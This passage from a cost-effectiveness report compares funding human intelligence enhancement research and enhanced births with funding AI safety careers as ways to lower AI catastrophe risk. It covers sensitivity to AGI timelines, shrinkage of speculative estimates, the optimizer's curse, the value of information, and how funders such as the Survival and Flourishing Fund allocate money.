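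Learning whether enhancement lowers or raises the risk can therefore be worth more than funding the programme. If the chance that it helps is 55%, funding it straight away averts an expected 100 microdooms. A donor who could first find out whether it would help, and fund it only if so, would avert an expected 550. No study could settle the question with certainty, because the answer depends partly on the careers that enhanced children choose decades from now. But researchers could start by counting how many of today's most able young people go into AI safety and how many go to work on capabilities. Agarwal and Gaule have already traced Olympiad contestants up to 2000, and following more recent ones into AI jobs would cost far less than a marmoset experiment.

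## Putting the numbers together

Estimating the cost of enhancement research, allowing for delay and failure, takes four inputs, and the cost of a safety career takes two. Some of these inputs come from published work, and the others are illustrative round guesses that a donor could replace.

### One worked comparison

Suppose one grant makes a strong enhancement method ready in year 10 instead of year 11, and the donor could otherwise fund an ordinary career in AI safety.

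| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microdooms averted by gaining the year, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year | 4,000 | sourced, from the model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* |
| Chance that AGI would otherwise cause a catastrophe | 0.2 | illustrative |
| Chance that the method works and the enhanced people succeed | 0.2 | illustrative |
| Cost of gaining the year | $100 million | illustrative |
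| Microdooms averted by one more safety career | 5.8 | sourced model, with a rough guess of 3,000 people in the field |
| Cost of a safety career | $4 million | illustrative |

Gaining the year averts 4,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 160 microdooms, at about $620,000 each. The safety career costs $690,000 per microdoom. The difference of about 10% is too small to favor either option, because several of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the discussion under *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, the student who built that calculator advised people to act on such comparisons only if one option looks about five times better than the other.

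The cost of speeding up the work by a year is hard to estimate. GeneSmith's $50 million estimate for growing eggs came from an Ovelle founder, who later explained that this sum would build a primate research facility, which would speed up the company's work by about a year. The founder added that the company immediately needed only $5 million to $10 million. The $100 million figure lies between the $12 million and $330 million per year in the earlier examples.

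The two probabilities of 0.2 matter just as much. Before any scaling down, *The benefit of intervening sooner* in effect sets both near 1, and at those values a year costs only $25,000 per microdoom.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes a single input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Microdooms averted | Price per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | $620,000 |
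| AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year | 290 | $340,000 |
| AGI has a 10% chance each year | 25 | $4 million |
| AGI has a 20% chance each year | 0.25 | $400 million |
| The year costs $1 billion | 160 | $6.2 million |
| The year costs $10 million | 160 | $62,000 |
| The grant gains half a year | 81 | $1.2 million |
| The net sign is 0.5 | 81 | $1.2 million |
| The net sign is 0.2 | 32 | $3.1 million |
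| The method works and its people succeed with a chance of 0.02 | 16 | $6.2 million |

Timelines affect the price most. Quadrupling the hazard rate from 5% to 20% multiplies the price by about 650, whereas quadrupling the cost only multiplies it by four. The hazard rate has a larger effect because it applies in every year of a wait that averages 50 years, so even a small change compounds.

The cost of a year comes next because its plausible range is so wide. Halving the acceleration has the same effect as doubling the cost. *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, the list Benson-Tilsen refers people to when they are looking for projects, says that outsiders generally struggle to speed up this field because scientists with significant resources already work on most of its parts.

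A net sign of 0.5 means a 75% chance of helping and a 25% chance of doing equal harm. It only doubles the cost per unit of expected benefit, compared with work that is certain to help. If the chance of helping is 60%, the net sign is 0.2 and the cost is five times as high.

Moderate doubts about the inputs quickly raise the cost estimate because they multiply. With a 10% hazard rate, ten times the cost, half the acceleration and a net sign of 0.5, averting a microdoom costs about $160 million.

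### The same timeline on both sides

Early AGI would also cut short a safety career. The calculator ends a career when AGI arrives, on the grounds that AI then either solves the problem or kills everyone. A student who graduates in 2029 and expects AGI around 2033 gets 3.6 working years. The calculator counts a beginner as 30% as productive as the average researcher for the first two years, 70% for the next two, and 80% after that, so those 3.6 years are worth only 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

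Applying these productivity figures to a 20-year career gives the cost of averting a given amount of risk at each hazard rate. This assumes that the risk averted is proportional to the research done and that the funder stops paying when AGI arrives.

| Chance of AGI each year | Expected working years | Price per microdoom, safety career | Price per microdoom, enhancement research |
|---|---|---|---|
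| 2% | 17 | $700,000 | $340,000 |
| 5% | 13 | $720,000 | $620,000 |
| 10% | 9 | $760,000 | $4 million |
| 20% | 5 | $860,000 | $400 million |

The cost of a safety career barely changes with the hazard rate, because if AGI arrives early, the funder avoids paying most of the remaining salary. The donor pays for an enhancement grant now, but the benefit arrives decades later, so the donor saves nothing if AGI arrives early. At $100 million per year gained, the two options cost the same at a hazard rate of about 5.5%, which puts the median arrival of AGI about 12 years away.

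Some people think a researcher would do as much good in a short career as in a long one, perhaps because work done just before AGI matters most. If a career averts 5.8 microdooms regardless of its length, its price falls to about $440,000 at a 5% hazard rate and $170,000 at 20%.

Comparing estimates that assume different AGI timelines is misleading. A safety career could cost as little as $280,000 per microdoom if AGI arrives in exactly eight years, while the $620,000 figure for enhancement assumes that AGI might take 50 years. If AGI takes eight years, the enhancement grant averts nothing. The calculator's creator made a similar point about extending it to pandemics. Covering both risks in one tool would force people to hold consistent beliefs, whereas someone with two separate calculators could assume in each that the other risk is much larger.

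Both estimates also have to use the same chance of catastrophe, which then mostly cancels out of the comparison. The calculator assumes that each doubling of the safety field removes 5% of the existing risk. With a 20% risk, a doubling removes one percentage point, close to the 1.2 points in the logarithmic model. A career in a field of 3,000 then costs about $830,000 per microdoom. The calculator originally used a 0.75% risk, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that its estimate was 25%, and the student corrected the attribution and warned that other numbers might also be wrong. At 0.75%, the safety career would cost $22 million per microdoom and the year of enhancement progress $16 million. Both prices are about 27 times higher than at 20%, so people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on which option is cheaper.

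The size of the safety field affects only one side of the comparison. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* noticed that each revision of the headcount had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number is probably 50% to 100% higher than the current count. That suggests a field of 1,650 to 2,200 people instead of 3,000, and a cost of $380,000 to $510,000 per microdoom for the next career.

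### The price of an enhanced birth

The earlier estimate of $170,000 per microdoom for an enhanced birth assumed a cost of $100,000, a safety share of 1% and a multiplier of 10. The rows below also account for the possibility that AGI arrives while the child is growing up or during their later career.

| Assumption | Price per microdoom |
|---|---|
| No allowance for delay | $170,000 |
| AGI has a 2% chance each year | $320,000 |
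| 5% chance each year | $780,000 |
| 10% chance each year | $3.5 million |
| 20% chance each year | $75 million |
| 5% chance, and 0.1% go into AI safety | $7.8 million |
| 5% chance, and each does three times as much as an ordinary researcher | $2.6 million |
| 5% chance, with a net sign of 0.5 | $1.6 million |

AGI timelines again affect the estimate most, but less than they do for research grants, because the donor pays for a birth only once the method exists. If AGI arrives before then, the donor keeps the money. The safety share is the next most important input.

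If parents pay for the births, the donor pays only the salaries of the children who choose safety work, once they have grown up. The cost is then about $72,000 per microdoom at a 5% hazard rate. Shorter timelines hardly change this figure, because the donor spends nothing while the children are growing up. A donor who expects parents to pay could save the money now and hire the graduates later, but this plan fails if nobody develops the method without the donor's help.

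Cheaper births do not help much when the IQ gain is small. According to *Embryo selection*, sequencing an embryo's whole genome cost about $500 in 2016, and a simpler test cost about $20. Retrieving the eggs costs more, at least $10,000 by Benson-Tilsen's figure in the comments under the *FAQ*. Suppose a donor pays $10,000 per birth for a gain of 3.5 IQ points, and 1% of the children would go into AI safety with or without screening. At a 5% hazard rate, the extra research then costs between $1.9 million and $9 million per microdoom, depending on how steeply research output rises with IQ. Far fewer than 1% of children from ordinary families would go into AI safety, so the true cost would be much higher.

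### Beliefs that come together

Changing one input at a time treats the inputs as independent, but people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree about several at once. The FAQ compares aligning AGI to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. Someone who agrees will doubt that ordinary research can lower the risk, expect a catastrophe unless something changes, and think enhanced people would have more to contribute. The next table gives illustrative inputs for such a pessimist and for someone who trusts today's researchers. Both expect a 5% chance of AGI each year and a cost of $100 million per year gained.

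| | Trusts today's researchers | Thinks they cannot solve alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe otherwise | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that enhancement succeeds where others would have failed | 5% | 20% |
| Risk that a full safety field could remove | 20 points | 2 points |
| Price per microdoom, enhancement research | $2.5 million | $140,000 |
| Price per microdoom, safety career | $720,000 | $7.2 million |

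Safety work is more than three times cheaper than enhancement for the first person, but enhancement is about 50 times cheaper for the second. Their cost ratios differ by a factor of about 180, even though they agree about timelines and laboratory costs.

If alignment is as hard as the Greek comparison suggests, a generation of geniuses may fail to solve it too. Lowering the pessimist's 20% chance of success to 2% raises the price of enhancement to $1.4 million, which is still a fifth of the price of a safety career on the pessimist's inputs. Benson-Tilsen also replies in the FAQ that enhanced people might find a way around the problem, such as keeping a strong ban in force or removing the motives for building AGI. He has said he is unsure whether this or solving alignment would be their greater contribution.

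Timelines and the net sign are also linked, because enhanced people are more likely to do harm if AGI is delayed by a lack of ideas than if it is delayed by a government ban. Suppose the hazard rate is 2% in both cases, but the net sign is 0.2 without a ban and 0.8 with one. Enhancement research then costs about $1.7 million per microdoom without a ban and $430,000 with one. TsviBT told a reader that he was counting on both long timelines and a pause.

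A pause can also make enhancement research competitive for a donor who expects AGI soon. At a 10% hazard rate, a 20-year pause that removes all danger while it lasts lowers its cost from $4 million to about $490,000. If the pause is uncertain, it has to be about 60% likely for enhancement research to match the safety career at $760,000.

### Ranges instead of best guesses

Most of these calculations multiply best guesses together. A simulation instead gives each input a range, draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The average result can be very different from the product of the best guesses.

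Suppose a donor thinks hazard rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% are equally likely. Using the average rate, 9.25%, gives 34 microdooms for the year gained, or $2.9 million each. Calculating the result for each rate and then averaging gives 120 microdooms, or about $830,000 each. The cost per microdoom falls by more than two thirds because the low hazard rates contribute 95% of the benefit, and averaging the rates first understates their contribution. A safety career costs about $730,000 per microdoom with the same mixture of timelines, so the two options are again almost equally cost-effective.

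The simulation should average microdooms rather than costs per microdoom, for the same reason as in the published estimates for technical safety research. Averaging the four costs here would give about $100 million per microdoom, because the 20% case alone has a cost of $400 million per microdoom.

A simulation also shows how often a grant has any effect. In the main example, gaining the year prevents a catastrophe in roughly one run out of 6,000. Safety grants are also unlikely to succeed. A commenter on the calculator pointed to a Rethink Priorities model of a small alignment project. Its default settings give a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good, so out of 1,000 runs, about 25 lower the risk and 11 raise it. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the net sign is 0.4, and applying that to the ordinary safety career raises its price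 from $690,000 to about $1.7 million. Another commenter advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

It is better to draw the worldview first and then the inputs that go with it. If every input were drawn independently, some runs would combine the pessimist's 90% risk with the optimist's confidence in ordinary research, which was the earlier problem. If the two people in the last table are equally likely to be right, enhancement research costs about $260,000 per microdoom and a safety career about $1.3 million. At a 10% hazard rate, enhancement research would cost $1.7 million and a safety career $1.4 million.

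### Testing the verdicts

People who have taken sides on enhancement mostly did so without a calculation like this one. In a discussion of GeneSmith's plans for gene editing in adults, a critic objected that powerful AI would probably arrive first. A supporter replied that even a two-in-three chance of AGI within 20 years only divides the value by three, and that the probability of success, the size of the benefit and the cost vary by much more. Those odds imply a hazard rate of about 5.3% a year, almost the rate in the main example. The factor of three is right for an adult method that does its work within 20 years. Embryo methods take longer, because the method has to be developed and the children have to grow up and do research. AGI comes first about 93% of the time, so the factor is nearer 15. That is still smaller than the gap between $12 million and $330 million for a year gained, so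 the supporter's argument holds at these odds. It fails for anyone who puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 99%, which corresponds to the 20% hazard rate in the sensitivity table.

The critic also thought that successfully preparing AI systems to do alignment research safely would be worth orders of magnitude more than enhancement. Another participant answered that the large AI companies will spend heavily on this work anyway, so a few million dollars from a donor would change little. If safety grants are ten times better than the logarithmic model implies, they cost about $72,000 per microdoom, and enhancement can compete at a 5% hazard rate only if a year costs less than about $12 million.

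Riccardo Zucco's comment on Benson-Tilsen's post calls enhancement a "secondary strategy" that could receive some of the money as a hedge. Benson-Tilsen conceded that it shouldn't immediately become a top priority and asked for more investigation. At a 10% hazard rate and $100 million per year gained, a dollar for enhancement does about a fifth as much good as a dollar for safety, so an individual donor has no reason to split a gift just for balance. The hedge makes more sense for donors as a group, because the first projects are probably the cheapest. At $12 million per year gained, enhancement costs $480,000 per microdoom even at a 10% rate, compared with $760,000 for a safety career. And if safety organisations cannot find enough good people to hire, a donor's real alternative is worse than that career.

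The FAQ goes further and says that enhancement should be a top priority even for people who are confident that AGI is near. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, a fundraising appeal, calls reprogenetics a "top-few priority" for reducing AI risk but admits that it is hard to say how much the project can speed things up. The table only partly supports the FAQ's conclusion. At a 10% hazard rate, which roughly matches the FAQ's example of excessive confidence, enhancement research costs five times as much as safety work on the baseline inputs. On the pessimist's inputs, it costs about $890,000, against $7.6 million for safety work. The conclusion therefore depends more on doubt about ordinary alignment research than on any argument about timelines. The FAQ acknowledges that it collects arguments for only one side and that some of them assume alignment is very difficult.

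The FAQ argues that if AGI is only five years away, almost nothing will help, so donors should concentrate on the scenarios where they have time. To test this, suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard rate is 20% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. Enhancement research then costs $3.4 million per microdoom and a safety career $810,000. If safety work achieves nothing when the hazard rate is 20%, its cost rises to $2.6 million, which closes most of the gap but still leaves it cheaper than enhancement research. A commenter who selected the FAQ for LessWrong's curated posts thought the argument should persuade even people with short timelines, unless they believe that people today can still affect what happens if AGI comes very soon.

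Yudkowsky and Soares make a more conditional case. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that people must weigh the practical and ethical problems of creating a team of engineered geniuses against the cost of extinction, "if no other solutions seem similarly promising." That condition fits the beliefs in the right-hand column of the table, where enhancement is about 50 times cheaper. Someone who held the beliefs in the left-hand column would think the condition fails.

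### The beliefs under which each option wins

The main disagreement is over the probability that today's researchers cannot solve alignment. The table below shows how high a donor must put that probability before enhancement research becomes cheaper than a safety career. The calculation weights the pessimist's inputs by that probability and the optimist's inputs by the remainder.

| Chance of AGI each year | A year costs $10 million | A year costs $100 million | A year costs $1 billion |
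|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | any | 5% | 53% |
| 5% | any | 12% | 70% |
| 10% | 6% | 56% | never |
| 20% | never | never | never |

These figures assume a net sign of 1. A net sign of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the cost of the year. At a 5% hazard rate, even modest doubt about ordinary research favours enhancement, provided that $100 million really can buy a year.

Alignment research is more cost-effective for donors who are nearly sure that AGI will arrive within 20 years without a long pause. It is also more cost-effective for donors who expect AGI to arrive more slowly, if they trust today's researchers and think either that speeding up enhancement by a year costs hundreds of millions of dollars or that enhancement is about as likely to do harm as good.

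Paying for enhanced births makes sense only for donors who believe that the method already exists, that parents are unwilling or unable to pay for it, and that, at a 5% hazard rate, about 1% or more of the children will choose safety work and do ten times as much as an ordinary researcher. Donors who expect parents to pay would do better to fund development of the method or hire the graduates.

A governance grant needs little political influence to beat both. If a strong licensing law would lower the risk by one percentage point, a $2 million campaign for it matches the $620,000 price of enhancement research by raising the law's chance of passing by about one in 3,100. To match the pessimist's price of $140,000, the campaign must raise that chance by about one in 690. A donor who thinks a campaign can do this, and that the law would not give a less careful developer the lead, should fund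 the campaign first.

Public health comes out ahead on direct benefits, but needs a strong assumption to do so on AI risk. Tyler Kolota, replying to TsviBT, argued that the world may be held back more by poor use of existing ideas than by a lack of new ones, in which case raising average intelligence would matter more than adding a few geniuses. At $1 per IQ point, lead removal would match the $690,000 safety career if one extra point for everyone on Earth lowered existential risk by about 1.2 percentage points. Extra safety careers would account for less than half of that reduction, so the rest would have to come from wiser voters, officials and engineers.

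## How much to trust the figures

This report has so far taken every price at face value, whether it came from salary data or from a remark by the founder of a fertility company. Figures built on guesses should be discounted more than figures built on evidence, because a large error alone can produce an impressive result. If an analyst multiplies five rough guesses and finds an option 100 times better than usual, the result is usually more likely to come from a bad guess than from an extraordinary option.

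Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with restaurants in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). One has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, and most people would sensibly trust the 4.75 more. He describes a beer-rating site that adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the restaurant with three reviews a score of 3.97 and the other 4.70.

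Karnofsky thinks donors should treat charities the same way. They should start from a prior, meaning what they would expect of a grant before seeing any estimate, and move towards the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior and the error follow bell curves, then

*adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)*

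Statisticians use a method called shrinkage to pull an estimate toward a prior, based on how widely the true value of grants varies and the typical size of the error. If the error grows along with the estimate, a higher estimate can end up worth less. With a prior of 0 and a spread of 1 in true values, an estimate of 1 with an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 0.01. Karnofsky was responding partly to people who told GiveWell that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

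### An example in powers of ten

Grants can differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose the typical grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the spread is one power of ten, so that about two-thirds of grants do between 0.1 and 10 units per dollar.

| Option | Estimate, compared with a typical grant | Error, in powers of ten | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
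|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 100 times (2 powers) | 2 | 0.2 | 10^0.4 = 2.5 times |
| Better evidenced | 10 times (1 power) | 1 | 0.5 | 10^0.5 = 3.2 times |

After the adjustment, the option that looked ten times better is slightly worse. Further evidence could restore its lead. If four independent estimates all came to 100 times, each with an error of two powers of ten, their combined error would be one power of ten and the adjusted figure would be 10 times. But calculations that use the same AGI forecast are not independent.

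The adjusted figures are medians, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below them. The averages reverse the ranking, at about 21 times for the speculative option and 12 for the better evidenced one, because the speculative option still has a larger chance of being enormously good. A donor who wants to avert the most microdooms in expectation should go by the average. But the average depends heavily on how good the very best grants can be. Under this prior, half of a random grant's expected value comes from the 1% chance that it is more than 200 times as good as the typical grant. If no grant can be more than 100 times as good as the typical one, the two averages are almost equal.

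People who object that shrinkage gives too little weight to rare large successes are therefore partly right. Using the median does this, and so does applying a bell curve to the ordinary scale, which makes a success like the eradication of smallpox practically impossible. Averaging over powers of ten takes such successes into account, but the donor then has to decide how good the best grants can be, and no data on AI risk can settle that.

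### The best-looking option

A donor who compares many options and funds the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be less cost-effective than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, as with embryo selection. So if ten projects are equally good and analysts typically misjudge each by a factor of ten, the best-looking one will seem about 35 times as good as it is. This overestimate shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of their original numbers.

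*The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal) simulates a choice between charities when some estimates are more speculative than others. The true effects of 30 charities vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The top-ranked charity then looks about 25% better than it is. When the errors for half of the charities are raised to 200, with true effects still drawn from the same distribution, a speculative charity comes top 93% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest would save nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplies the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8. Picking the highest adjusted estimate does better than either picking the highest raw estimate or ignoring the speculative charities.

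That result depends on the two groups being equally good and equally varied. If the true effects of speculative projects vary four times as much as the other group's, just as their errors do, both groups deserve the same discount. Supporters of enhancement could argue that their projects vary more, since most will achieve nothing and one might change the outcome.

An error affects a ranking less when the options share it. A mistake about AGI timelines raises or lowers the estimated value of every enhancement project together, so a donor can trust a comparison between two ways of making human eggs more than a comparison between one of them and alignment research.

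### Where does the prior come from?

Karnofsky concedes that the prior is hard to justify. When the beer site lowered its number of imaginary reviews, its rankings changed dramatically. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was among the best 5%, and worked out what a typical charity would then cost. The answer is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they span a factor of ten.

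The example in powers of ten is just as sensitive. If the spread of true values is two powers of ten instead of one, the speculative option shrinks to 10 times and the better evidenced one to 6.3 times. The speculative option moves ahead once the spread exceeds about 1.4 powers of ten, at which point grants commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of 26.

The estimates for a set of options give some evidence of how much their true cost-effectiveness varies. *Hierarchical* Bayesian methods use that evidence, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, discusses them. The estimates for the nine programmes that the Center for AI Safety compared have a standard deviation of about 1.15 powers of ten. Some of that is error, so the true spread is probably smaller, which favours heavy shrinkage. But one organisation chose these programmes, and grants across unrelated fields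 may vary more.

A former GiveWell analyst goes further in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He argues that the data for a proper prior almost never exist in this kind of work, and that a made-up prior lends false precision to ordinary judgement. He would prefer donors to use several different models and favour grants whose results they can observe soon. Donors can observe results sooner from a training programme than from a technology whose first beneficiaries will not graduate for decades.

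### How good is the evidence on each side?

Safety estimates rest on guesses too. A commenter on *[Link] The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* worries about ranking AI safety research against cash transfers to poor families, because the uncertainty about safety is so much larger. The evidence for safety grants is better than the evidence for intelligence enhancement, but only slightly better on the most important input.

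The numbers in brackets in the table are rough guesses at the factor by which each input is typically too high or too low. A 6 means the true value could easily be six times higher or lower.

| Input | Ordinary safety career | Enhancement research |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | a guess that a full field removes 20 points of risk (6) | a guess that the method works and enhanced people succeed where others fail (6) |
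| Timing | work starts at once, so timelines barely matter | forecasts of AGI several decades ahead (6) |
| Cost | known salaries, uncertain computing costs (2) | one founder's figure for one part of the method (5) |
| People already in the field | headcounts that differ by a factor of nearly three (1.5) | not used |
| Sign | a short record of past safety work (2) | the career choices of people not yet born (3) |
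| Combined | 8 | 24 |

The combined figures assume that the errors are independent. The best-measured number in the comparison is the polygenic score, which is on the enhancement side, but the strong methods would use it far outside its tested range. For iodine and lead, the guesswork is mainly in converting IQ points into microdooms.

Adjusting for these errors narrows the gap in the earlier comparison considerably. The cheapest enhancement project described so far, at $12 million per year gained, costs about $75,000 per microdoom at a 5% hazard rate. A safety career costs $720,000, so enhancement looks almost ten times cheaper. But if a typical grant costs $1 million per microdoom, which is within the range of published prices, and true prices have a spread of one power of ten, the adjusted prices are about $410,000 and $830,000. Enhancement is still cheaper, but only by a factor of two,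 and the student who built the AI safety calculator advised acting only on a factor of about five.

Powers of ten are always positive, so they cannot represent a grant that raises the risk. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donor group Giving What We Can, made a similar point in reply to Karnofsky, noting that some health programmes do net harm. The factor of 3 for whether enhancement helps or harms is therefore only a crude adjustment, and it is too small for anyone who thinks the chance of harm is close to 50%.

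### What would be worth finding out

A donor can also spend money to improve the inputs. The value of information is how much more the donor would achieve by choosing after learning something than by choosing now. It is zero if nothing the donor could learn would change the choice.

Consider again the donor who thinks hazard rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% are equally likely and has $100 million to spend. Spending it on safety averts about 130 microdooms, and buying one year of enhancement progress averts about 120. If the donor could learn the true rate beforehand, and buy the year only at 2% or 5%, the average would be about 175. Perfect information would therefore be worth paying almost a quarter of the budget for. Nobody can sell it, but even partial information could be worth several million dollars, and some of it would be cheap:

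- Panels that already exist could ask people with short timelines what they would expect if 2035 passed without AGI, which a published median doesn't reveal.
- A funder could check the price of a year's acceleration by asking several laboratories separately what an extra $10 million would bring forward, and what their investors would pay for anyway.
- Independent geneticists could check the unpublished predictors of IQ on siblings, using data that already exist.

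Counting how many recent Olympiad contestants have gone into AI would help show whether the effect of intelligence enhancement is positive or negative. The most important input to the safety estimate is whether today's researchers can solve alignment, and no cheap study would tell us much about that.

A small exploratory grant can be better than any of these studies, because the donor can drop the project if it fails. Suppose a $3 million test of chromosome selection has a 10% chance of showing that a further $10 million would buy a year. At a 5% hazard rate, that $10 million would avert 160 microdooms, compared with 14 if spent on safety. The test is then worth about 15 microdooms in expectation, while $3 million of safety work averts about 4. The donor only needs to know that the chance of success is above about 3%, not which field is better overall. At a 10% hazard rate, the chance would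 have to be above 33%, so the $3 million would probably do more good in safety.

### How funders decide

Large funders rarely choose between fields by comparing cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell, which relies on models more than most funders, calls cost-effectiveness its most important input but doesn't base decisions on it alone. It also discounts weak evidence by hand. According to titotal, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that benefit comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment.

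Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, wrote in the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you* that the optimizer's curse is a problem for his organisation too, and one reason he likes worldview diversification. This means giving each of several plausible outlooks its own share of the money instead of spending it all on the option with the highest estimate. Combining the outlooks in one calculation would not have the same effect. When the pessimist and the optimist about alignment had equal weight, the pessimist's inputs accounted for about 95% of the expected benefit of enhancement. Separate budgets limit how much a donor can lose by trusting one extreme estimate, but they also mean funding some projects that rank lower on the donor's own best guess.

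The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a documented example of a funder that supports both fields. Its money in the 2026 rounds comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Its application page (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026) lists a main track with $10 million to $20 million and six Recommenders, along with two smaller tracks on freedom and fairness. The enhancement round has its own Recommenders and a budget about a seventh the size of the three tracks' combined budget. Only those Recommenders read the round's applications, so no Recommender has to rank an enhancement project against an alignment project. The division of money between the two is set in advance through the budgets. The announcement defends the enhancement round by arguing that it offers people a way to keep pace with AI, but it doesn't estimate how much risk the money would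 remove.

Within a round, the fund uses what it calls the S-Process (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each Recommender states how valuable another dollar would be for each applicant at every level of funding. An algorithm then cycles through the Recommenders, each time giving a little money to the applicant that Recommender values most at that point. A project can therefore get money because one Recommender believes in it strongly, even if the others would give it nothing. This protects unusual ideas that an average score would rule out, but it also favours projects that somebody has overrated. The algorithm doesn't discount high valuations that rest on thin evidence, so the Recommenders have to do that themselves.

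The funder's priorities also matter. Liron Shapira, a Recommender in the main track, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Tallinn's stated priorities, with AI extinction risk first, ultimately determine what gets funded. Other donors can now use the same method. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes a platform, with a first round of about $20 million, where anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join as a funder. Funders can choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own, or fund organisations directly.
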